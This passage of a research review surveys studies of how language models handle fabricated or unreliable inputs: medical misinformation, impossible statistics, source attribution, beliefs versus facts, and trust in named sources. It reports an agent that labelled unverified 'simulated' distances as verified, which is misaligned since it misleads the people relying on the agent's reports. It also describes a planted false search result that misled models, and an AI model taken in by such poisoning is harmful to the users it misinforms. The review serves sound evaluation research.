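The team then added a caution to the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a summary from the researchers' institution, describes it as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable token, gave no significant improvement. This suggests that the elaborations are the models' most probable responses to such a prompt, not occasional results of random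 sampling.

GPT-5, a newer model, did worse without a mitigation prompt but far better with one. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs by default, but in only 7.67% with the prompt. A model's default rate is therefore a poor guide to how it can perform when warned.

Hallucinations differ in how much harm they could cause. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained an invented element. By the broadest count, 89.8% of the 500 answers contained a hallucination, usually a citation that the researchers couldn't verify. Only 13.0% contained an error that might change a patient's treatment. The rate was 26.7% for questions with an invented element and 1.8% for the rest. Part of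 this gap comes from the scoring rules, under which a made-up treatment protocol, the main category of serious error, could be counted only for questions with an invented element. The questions were designed as a stress test, so these percentages don't estimate how often such errors occur in a clinic.

Omar's group has since run a much larger test with 20 models and 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The prompts were drawn from hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, the models' safeguards couldn't reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

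### Which of these failures could a label address?

Someone who knew of the problem could have marked the altered passage about the singer as unverified, or dated the old price list. A hospital system could mark a test name it could not find in its catalogue. But the appointment record was already correct, so a label would only have confirmed a value that the model then distorted. And no label on the admissions material could have supplied the missing minimum grade.

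A label might still prompt a model to admit that a fact is missing. If the Minecraft passages had been labelled with the date March 2025, a model could have inferred that copper horse armour might be newer than its sources. Thakur and colleagues note that their prompt didn't mention this possibility, and they haven't tested whether mentioning it would reduce premise denials.

Joren and colleagues tested a different kind of label, which records whether the context as a whole contains enough information to answer the question. One program assigned the label, and another combined it with the model's stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The model that wrote the answers didn't receive the label, so the result doesn't show that models use such labels.

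Models might not always heed a label. The user who wanted to keep the flight had plainly corrected the instruction, but the agent still acted on the old one. In Mohammadi's pilot, models dropped words like "most" and "many", and they could drop "unverified" too.

The medical cautions are more encouraging, but they applied to the whole prompt and didn't identify the false detail. The researchers scored only the response to that detail. A model that also doubted the patient's genuine test results would have scored just as well, so the large reductions aren't yet evidence that the cautions made models distrust only the false detail.

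## Can models tell sound statements from unsound ones without labels?

In the tests of medical cautions, the researchers had planted a false detail, so they knew it was there. In ordinary use, nobody may know which statements need a label, so the model's ability to judge its inputs without help matters. It would have to spot flaws in a claim, remember whether a statement came from the user or from its own earlier output, and distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and the results differ considerably.

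### Impossible statistics in a group chat

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether six models would discount a source whose figures could not be right. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting numbers, and then made its own estimate. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst. The analyst sometimes gave a bare number and sometimes described a sensible method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. In other versions, the analyst used technical jargon that didn't fit the task. Each of the three scenarios had its own impossible figure:

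- **Customer retention.** The analyst reports that 75% of customers stay, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values the data support) of 74.97–75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%.
- **Advertising returns.** The analyst compares 14 regions, half of which saw the adverts, and reports a p-value of 0.00003. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the adverts did nothing. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.
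- **Disease prevalence.** The analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, but measurements this noisy can't correlate above about 0.75.

The Source Preference Index (SPI) measures how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

SPI = (ŷ − c)/(a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources' figures. Suppose the other sources put retention at 85%, 82% and 80%, so c is 82.3%, and the analyst puts it at 49%. The SPI is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and answers 82.3%, and 1 if it answers 49%. If it answers 54%, the SPI is (54 − 82.3)/(49 − 82.3) = 0.85.

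The researchers also asked each model to review the analyst's claim on its own. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the useful measure is how often a model named the actual flaw. All six models named the flaw in the retention interval claim in 95–100% of reviews. For the disease correlation, five models named it in 75–97% of reviews and GPT-5.4 in 20%. For the advertising p-value, the best model named it in 23% of reviews and two models never did.

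In the group chat, the same flaws affected the models' judgement much less. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to a sensible method increased the analyst's influence (SPI). Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much, when it should not have increased it at all. The models largely ignored the analyst who used irrelevant jargon, so they were judging the method to some extent but not checking the numbers against it.

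The 74% combines three rather different results. In the advertising scenario, models had rarely spotted the flaw even in isolation, so they had little ability to spot it in the chat. In the retention scenario, where the flaw is most obvious, some models did discount it. Pradhan and Goley calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate, across all the chats. For Claude Opus 4.5, the analyst's share was 72% with valid statistics, 60% with impossible ones and 60% with none. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shares were 66%, 44% and 44%. On average, then, these two models gave the analyst no more weight with an impossible interval than with no statistics.

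The disease scenario is the best evidence that models have an ability they don't use. Five of the six models could usually name the flaw in isolation, yet all six gave the analyst a larger share of influence when the correlation was impossible than when it was valid.

Sometimes a model noticed the problem and followed the analyst anyway. In one retention trial, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but still decided to give the analyst's work "significant weight", and settled on an estimate of 52–55% when the analyst had said 49% and the others about 82%. The researchers could read the reasoning of five models. These questioned the impossible interval in 12–29% of retention trials, and still endorsed the analyst in 48–77% of those cases. In the other two scenarios they questioned the figures at most 6.3% of the time. (A language model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately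 with a human about what counted as questioning.)

### A checklist of what to look for

Pradhan and Goley tried three added instructions in chats where the analyst stood alone. A general request to evaluate the sources critically changed little. The most specific instruction was a checklist that told the model to compare the reported precision with the sample size, compare correlations with known limits, check that the method suited the study, and give less weight to any source that failed. This is a best case, because the checklist's writer has to know which faults to expect.

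The table gives each model's SPI before and after the researchers added the checklist, calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
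| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

No model achieved selective trust, though GPT-5.4 came closest. Opus and Sonnet relied much less on the impossible statistics but also disregarded much of the valid evidence. Haiku's reliance on the impossible statistics hardly changed, and Qwen and OLMo followed the analyst more whether the evidence was valid or impossible.

Pradhan and Goley call this "blanket skepticism", which seems too strong given their results. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models (from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus, for instance), so the checklist did help models tell the two apart. But it also raised or lowered their general trust in the analyst, and a user who wants to keep the good evidence would have to correct for that.

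### What the probes found

Probes of Qwen and OLMo suggest why the numbers had so little effect. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on one scenario and tested them on another, to find signals that aren't tied to one set of figures. In the group chat, a probe that distinguished a suitable method from unsuitable jargon transferred well, with an average AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe that distinguished valid from impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the models were given the claims in isolation, the AUROCs for statistics were 0.87 and 0.88.

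These last two figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because they count a probe as successful if it separates the two groups in either direction. The probes trained on the disease scenario ranked the retention claims exactly backwards, so even in isolation there was no single signal for "these numbers are wrong". Some of the information did remain in the group chat, where a probe trained and tested on the retention scenario alone scored 0.995 in OLMo. The model represented that particular interval as different, but not in a way that carried over to other kinds of bad figure.

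Probe results are correlational, so the researchers also scrambled Qwen's representation of the analyst's message, then restored it one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned. The message strongly affected the estimate when the analyst was alone, and the estimate recovered in nearly the same pattern for valid and impossible statistics.

Post-training doesn't seem to have helped much with detecting impossible statistics. Across four stages of OLMo's post-training, the difference in SPI between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06, while the difference between a suitable and an unsuitable method grew from 0.44 to 0.61. Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent with the study they describe, so a model learns from its training text that a careful-sounding method is a good sign but sees almost no bad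 numbers from which it could learn to detect them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

Other experiments have found a similar gap. *CausalT5k* (2026) gave five older models 1,000 problems containing a mistake in causal reasoning, such as ignoring a third factor that could explain a result. The models named the mistake in 77–91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and then ignored it in their answer. GPT-4o, for example, detected 83.2% of the mistakes but gave a final answer consistent with its diagnosis in only 35.3% of cases.

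*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) put errors into the intermediate steps of mathematics problems. A probe on the models' activations detected the corrupted context almost perfectly, but its output didn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't predict this any better. This differs from Pradhan and Goley's result, where the general signal was missing from the activations during the task. Apparently, a model can fail either because it doesn't represent the flaw in a usable form or because it does, but its answer doesn't depend on that representation.

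In longer tasks, evidence against an error may stay in the context for many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by AI agents and found 68 in which something contradicted the error before its effects appeared. The agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified, so a model can itself attach a false status label. These runs all failed, so the count leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent caught the mistake.

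### Searching among unlabelled sources

A model can't check the claims in web search results by inspection, but it can compare them. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial collections of web pages, with 15,476 articles in all. The articles were about invented people, companies and events, so models had to search rather than answer from what they had learned in training. In half the trials, Shah and Ozgur placed one false article at the top of the first set of results. Several independent articles supported the truth, while the false claim typically appeared only once. The models could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

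That one article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models had the means to catch the error, but they rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers. The attack put the article at the top of the list, so the drop doesn't estimate the effect of a false page further down.

Models are better at rejecting a false claim when it comes without supporting evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5's average rating for the most subtle claims was 1.94, but it rose to 3.91 when the researchers attached fabricated evidence. One language model had drafted this evidence, and others had revised it until it no longer contradicted well-known facts. Across all the models, belief in the false claims rose by 93.0%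 on average.

A careful reader might not have done much better. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and a reader who can't check it has some reason to believe it. The experiment mainly shows the limits of judging a statement by its content, because a reader needs to know where a good enough forgery came from to recognise it.

### Remembering who said what

A model that cannot tell which statements it generated may later treat one of its fabrications as something the user told it. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for the corresponding human ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or imagination. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families.

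The test used pairs of words. In some trials the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second, while in others the user supplied only the first and the model generated the second. The model then had to identify whether the second word came from the user or from itself. Because the word appeared in the model's reply in both cases, answering correctly required using what the user wrote.

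When the question came straight after the word, every model identified its own words 100% of the time. Results for the user's words varied widely, and many of the errors came from misreading. When asked to repeat the user's word, a model sometimes wrote a different one, which makes it hard to say whose word it was. When models copied the word correctly, their estimated accuracy at naming the source was at least 91% in every model that allowed a reliable estimate.

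Copying errors and attribution errors need separate counts because one can fall while the other rises, as happened with Gemma 3 12B. When the whole task came in a single message, the model miscopied 63.2% of the user's words but correctly attributed all 53 that it copied accurately. When the task came in several messages, it miscopied only 10.4%, but it attributed only 53.5% of the accurately copied words to the user, barely better than guessing.

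In another experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering questions about sources. They averaged 47.6% accuracy on their own words and 66.4% on the user's. Misreading doesn't explain this. Without feedback on their answers, the models were right about 79.1% of the user's words they had copied correctly and 67.9% of those they had not.

Without feedback, the models averaged 76.3% on the user's words and 38.5% on their own. This gap is what happens when a model tends to answer "the user" whatever the truth, so it doesn't mean that models remember the user's words better. Most of the models showed almost no ability to tell the two apart in this condition, with Llama 3.3 70B the clear exception. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

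Telling the models after each answer whether they had been right brought both averages to about 57% but did not solve the problem. Gemma 3 12B began to give systematically reversed answers. Llama 3.3 70B became somewhat more accurate in the shorter conversations, but it also became more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Recalling single words is a very limited test of memory, and none of the six models is a leading commercial one. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default. If that was too short for the whole conversation, some early word pairs may have dropped out, and no model could have attributed those. The direction of the errors is still worrying for anyone who relies on stored conversations, because it makes something the model made up look like something the user said.

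Evidence from real conversations is much weaker. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a document that a user and a model had written together. The user asked whether "we" were sneaking another section into the methodology, and the model replied that "you've been sneaking" theoretical content into it. This is one case from Bensen's own sessions, so it can't show how often this happens.

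A model might instead try to recognise its own work without remembering the conversation. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to name which of ten models had written a passage, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes tell when text inserted in their name isn't what they intended to write, by comparing it with their earlier internal activity. This check needs a trace of that activity, which a note saved as plain text doesn't contain.

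A model with direct access to internal activity can still be wrong about whose it is. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) linked a model to another model's stored internal memory and asked whether it contained another participant's memory. A Qwen model said yes 96.1% of the time, but it also said yes 93.9% of the time when the linked memory was a copy of its own. With no link, it said yes 1.1% of the time. The model could therefore detect an added memory but not reliably identify whose it was.

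### What someone believes and what is so

"Mary believes the server is out of memory" doesn't mean that it is. A model that treats her belief as fact will repeat her mistake if she is wrong. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs (summarised in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, 2025). Models released from May 2024 onwards had an average accuracy of 91.1% on true statements and 91.5% on false ones. But when they had to acknowledge a belief that a user had introduced with "I believe that…", they were on average 34.3% less likely to do so if the belief was false than if it was true.

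The models tended to correct the user instead. This is almost the opposite of a carried-forward error, because the model relies on its own information about the facts over what the user said they believed. The problem was largely confined to beliefs stated in the first person. For beliefs attributed to somebody else, such as Mary, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

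Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test on ten open models, including the newer Qwen 3.5 family. Each question had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 500 true and 500 false claims for X, and the right answer was always yes. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower for false claims, and with "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

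Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to "task confusion", in which the model answers whether X is true instead of the question asked. When the model checked the facts in its reasoning, it answered only 25.1% of the questions about false claims correctly, against 75.8% with other kinds of reasoning. That comparison is correlational, so they also changed the instructions. Accuracy on false claims averaged 48.3% across four common expressions of belief. It rose to 80.7% when they told the model that its job was not fact-checking, and fell to 37.2% when they told it to check the facts. With the no-checking instruction, Qwen 3.5 35B's accuracy on "I believe" rose from 33% to 96%, while Gemma 3 27B already scored 97% without it.

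The models could therefore do the task but often misinterpreted the question. Some people would probably do the same, since "Do I believe that X?" is an odd thing to ask right after saying that you do. The high scores also call for some caution, because the right answer was always yes and a model that agreed with everything would get full marks. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed commercial models, which may behave differently.

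In their tests, when users said they were 0% to 80% confident in a claim, the five largest models acknowledged this at least 73% of the time. At 100%, accuracy on false claims dropped by 18–48 points, depending on the model. But the errors didn't simply increase with how sure the user sounded. Across all ten models, the accuracy gap between true and false claims was about as large for "vaguely remember" (50 points) as for "am certain" (49 points).

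A fairer test asks about both the belief and the fact, so a model that agrees with everything will fail. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. In a related test, models had to work out a character's belief from what that character had seen. Three models with about 3 billion parameters could not do this reliably, while three with about 7 billion succeeded, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

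The researchers then looked for the mechanism by copying small parts of the activations from one example into another. They found that one part holds the colour without marking it as merely believed, and changing it altered answers about the cup as readily as answers about Anna's belief. A separate part, at the end of the question, determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. The interventions provide causal evidence for this account in three families of open models, though only with short, simple texts.

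On this account, the model looks up the answer in the text when the question arrives. In these tests, the text still contained the words "Anna believes". A stored note that kept only "the cup is blue" would not have shown that this was only Anna's belief.

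## Do models give more weight to reliable sources when the source is named?

In the note "Anna believes the cup is blue", the words "Anna believes" are a source label. Keeping this label is useful only if a model reading the note gives Anna's statement the weight it deserves, and gives more weight to someone better informed. Researchers have tested this with invented sources, real news outlets, and informants whose past accuracy the model can see. The results seem at first to contradict each other.

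In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of web passages that disagreed, for example on whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models' answers agreed more often with passages that were closely relevant to the question, and adding an opening line that announced the topic also helped. Scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference. Because the models didn't see the web addresses, the experiment couldn't show whether they would have favoured a government agency over a blog.

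### Registries, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, named the sources in their prompts. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, so no model could know the right answer. In one prompt, the model has to choose between two birth dates for a woman called Sarah Kim. A table from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" gives 14 August 1987, and an otherwise identical table from a social media user, @AthleticRecess3286, gives 15 October 1986.

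The team built 7,440 such pairs and ran them on 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Many models favour whichever table comes first (or second), so every pair appeared in both orders. The measure is the source preference, SP:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. If a model gives the 1987 date a 50% probability without sources, and 65% once the registry and the social media user are named, the SP is 15 percentage points in the registry's favour. The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for that date.

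All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked "No source available". Overall, they gave the most weight to governments, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and the overall ranking held when the prompt was reworded. Models also gave more weight to newspapers with a higher stated circulation and to accounts with more followers. The circulation advantage disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just favouring big numbers.

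The effect can be small even when the ranking is consistent. In Gemma 3 4B, the SP for a government source was 29.6 points when the other table had no source, but only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user.

The models also rarely abstained when given the option. The researchers repeated the test with a third answer, "Can't be answered", which is surely the right one when two tables conflict and neither has a source. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave that answer a probability above 50%, and the three OLMo 2 models gave it 1% or less.

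### When a weak source repeats itself

The ranking was easy to reverse. When the prompt included a second copy of the social media user's table, all 13 models switched from the government's answer to the user's. The average shift was 30.0 points, although the copy came from the same user and added no evidence.

Two witnesses are normally better than one, so some movement towards a majority would be reasonable. A separate test checked whether the number of sources explained the shift. When two different users each had their own copy of the table, the average shift was 33.9 points, barely more than when the table was simply duplicated. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government's answer. The models were therefore responding almost entirely to how often the text appeared rather than how many sources it had.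 People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate if they have encountered it before.

An added instruction to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, even when the student saw a duplicated table and the teacher didn't. The student minimised

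L = 0.2 · KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 · KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences in place, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

Training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used governments and social media users. With a prompt about credibility added, the effect of repeating an unsourced table against a government one fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a cut of 79.2%. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. When the government's table competed with a social media user's, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. As a result, when the user's table was repeated, the government's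 answer went from about 30 points behind to about 2 points ahead.

After training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like one table with two names, so it may have learned to discount real agreement along with copying. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate would have had the same effect in this experiment. Duplicates are much harder to delete in a real collection, where ten websites may repeat one rumour in different words.

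### Real outlets and numerical answers

A model can tell what kind of source the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" is from its name, but to judge a real newspaper's accuracy it usually needs to have learned something about that paper. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 132 real news outlets, each with a reliability score that combined the ratings of several organisations. In each of nearly 670,000 trials, a model answered a question with a number, was told what figure an outlet had given, and answered again.

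Suppose the question is how many countries there are in Africa, and the model says 50. The true answer is 54. The experimenters multiply it by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to get the outlet's figure, so the model might learn that the outlet said 27. If it now answers 40, it has moved by 10. The "improvement" on offer compares the two errors:

|50 − 54| − |27 − 54| = 4 − 27 = −23

The negative sign means the outlet's figure is worse than the model's own. If the outlet had reported 54, the improvement would have been +4.

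Source discernment is the rank correlation, over many trials, between the size of the move and the outlet's reliability. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the move and the improvement, so a model with good truth discernment would move further for 54 than for 27. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and a model that ignores the relevant property scores 0. A related measure is how often the more reliable outlet caused the larger move in pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier, which would be 50% by chance.

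| Model | Source discernment | More reliable outlet caused the larger move | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 51% | 0.16 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |

Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the models as near chance on both kinds of discernment. That is plainly right for sources, but it holds for truth only on average, because the models differ a lot. GPT-5 had some ability to move towards better figures, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to move further for worse ones. Across all trials, models that began with a wrong answer moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of trials versus 21.3%).

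Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability, with rank correlations of 0.07 and 0.03, but both effects were very small. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation.

Some features of the design push the scores towards zero. The formula uses the raw size of the move, so the same correlation combines questions on very different scales, such as populations and percentages. The paired comparison avoids this, but it counts ties as half a win, and the models left their answer unchanged in nearly half the trials. But even if half of the pairs were ties, the more reliable outlet would have won only about 54% of the rest. The models also started with the correct answer in over a third of trials. A model that already answers correctly that Africa has 54 countries should not move towards 27, whichever newspaper reports it.

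Another objection is that the prompt sounds like hearsay, because the user only reports what an outlet said. To test this, the team told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement, or showed them the statement as a search result. Neither change had a measurable effect on source discernment.

Larger and newer models generally had better truth discernment. Source discernment rose from 0.03 in GPT-4o mini to 0.06 in GPT-4o, but fell back to 0.03 in GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge a figure, but that judging an outlet requires facts about it.

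### Rating the source first

One version of the prompt asked the model to score the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and to change its answer more for reliable outlets. Source discernment rose to 0.089, which was roughly two to three times the usual level but still very low.

The models' scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the outlets' real reliability, so they reflected it fairly well but imperfectly. The size of the models' moves had a correlation of 0.46 with their own scores, so the models applied those scores only in part. The 0.46 may overstate how much they did so, because the model wrote its score after seeing the outlet's figure, and an absurd figure could have lowered both the score and the move.

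Another prompt, which described the task as weighing new evidence against a prior belief in proportion to the source's reliability, also improved source discernment. However, the models then changed their answers too readily and abandoned more correct ones. In a small test reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

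### Why the two results differ

The obvious explanation for these findings is that models respond to the kind of source but hardly at all to differences in reliability between real outlets. The label alone shows how a registry differs from an anonymous account, but all 132 outlets were news organisations, so telling them apart requires knowing about the individual outlets.

Research on news preferences shows this can't be the whole explanation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but attributed to different real outlets, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 strongly favoured some outlets over others, and models with strong preferences ranked them in a similar order.

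The preferences also affected choices between real articles. For 3,855 news events, the researchers gave models one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. An instruction not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

So models do distinguish between real outlets, and the studies' results probably differ because their tasks did. Khan and colleagues asked models to judge the quality of two named sources against each other. Schuster and colleagues also presented two sources side by side, and gave the models nothing else to base a choice on. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for a number and named only one outlet, so the model was choosing between that outlet's figure and its own earlier answer. Models seem to use information about the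 outlet when the question prompts them to compare sources, and mostly not to use it otherwise. The modest gain from rating the outlet first fits this explanation, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has run all three tasks with the same sources and models.

A strong preference for a source isn't necessarily a good one. Most of the larger models in the news test favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and some models favoured accounts with fewer followers. The form of the label also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. But the preferences did adapt sensibly to the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

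### Sources with a track record

If models' only problem were not knowing which outlets are reliable, showing them each source's record should fix it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested this on 13 models, some of them much newer than those in the outlet study. Two sources make conflicting reports, and the prompt gives the share of each source's earlier reports that proved correct. The researchers then swap the two records, change nothing else, and measure how far the model's choices shift toward the source that now has the better record. If nothing else separates the reports, a sensible reader would always side with the source with the better record, and the shift would be 100 points.

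| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when histories were exchanged | Shift when evidence was independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

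Every model in the table could identify the source with the better record when asked directly. GPT-6 Sol always used this information and Qwen3.8 never did, so a failure to identify the better source can't explain the difference. The last column concerns whether the reports came from separate observations or traced back to one. This strongly affected GPT-5.4's answers, which suggests that some newer models might be less influenced by the duplicated tables than the 13 older ones were, though nobody has reported testing the newer models on those tables.

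Instructions can change how much weight models give to a source's track record. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models the evidence as a structured list, then added a principle for weighing it. In the two models with 27 billion parameters, the principle increased the effect of the track record by 39 and 47 points over the list alone. In the 9-billion-parameter model, neither the list nor the principle produced a comparable response to the record. With the principle added, all three models still answered correctly every time a trusted record settled the question.

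In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how much a source's past accuracy affects models' confidence in its next claim. Six models read a log of two villagers' weekly forecasts of a river's level. Over 20 weeks, one villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times. If they stay as accurate as they were in the log, their next forecasts have about a 90% and a 50% chance of being right, so a model's confidence in them should differ by about 40 percentage points. The difference was 41 points for Qwen3.5 27B and 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 19 for GPT-5 and 16 for Llama 3.3 70B.

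The villagers then gave opinions on other matters, such as whether a summer fever came from the goat pens. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence that someone is right about fevers. Yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 favoured the better forecaster slightly more on these natural causes than on the river. Three other models kept much of their preference for the better forecaster, and Llama kept almost none. When the villagers blamed spirits, the forecasting record added at most 6 points in any model, partly because the models gave such claims almost no credence to begin with. In a version of the story where spirits exist, four of the five models that had used the record for natural causes still gave it much less weight for spirits.

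The method a source claimed to use also mattered. When the better forecaster said its forecasts came from a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, the advantage on natural causes fell by 5 to 18 points, even though the log was the same.

Describing a source can also make a model ignore what the source reports. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from, based partly on the report of a person who had drawn another chip. If one urn is 70% red and the other 30% red, a report of a red chip from someone who tells the truth 80% of the time should raise the chance of the mostly red urn from 50% to 62%. A model that rates the person's reliability at exactly 50% ignores the report and leaves that chance at 50%.

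Models did this in 13% of sessions when the prompt gave no description of the person. Where the racial gap was widest, a model did it in 46% of sessions for a person described as Black and 9% for one described as white, often with an explanation that it had disregarded race. A warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate across descriptions. It helped to give the models a record of whether earlier reports had been true, which a twelve-round version did by updating them after each round. By the last rounds, four of the five model configurations trusted Black and white reporters with identical records almost equally, with a gap below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

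### Authorship labels and advice

A source label is less useful when the reader can judge the content directly. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people and three models online comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. The labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI system or a mixture of the two. People rated the logic of the fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the label said that a human had written them, against 2.40 with no label. The ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little, which was the right response because a comment's logic doesn't depend on who wrote it.

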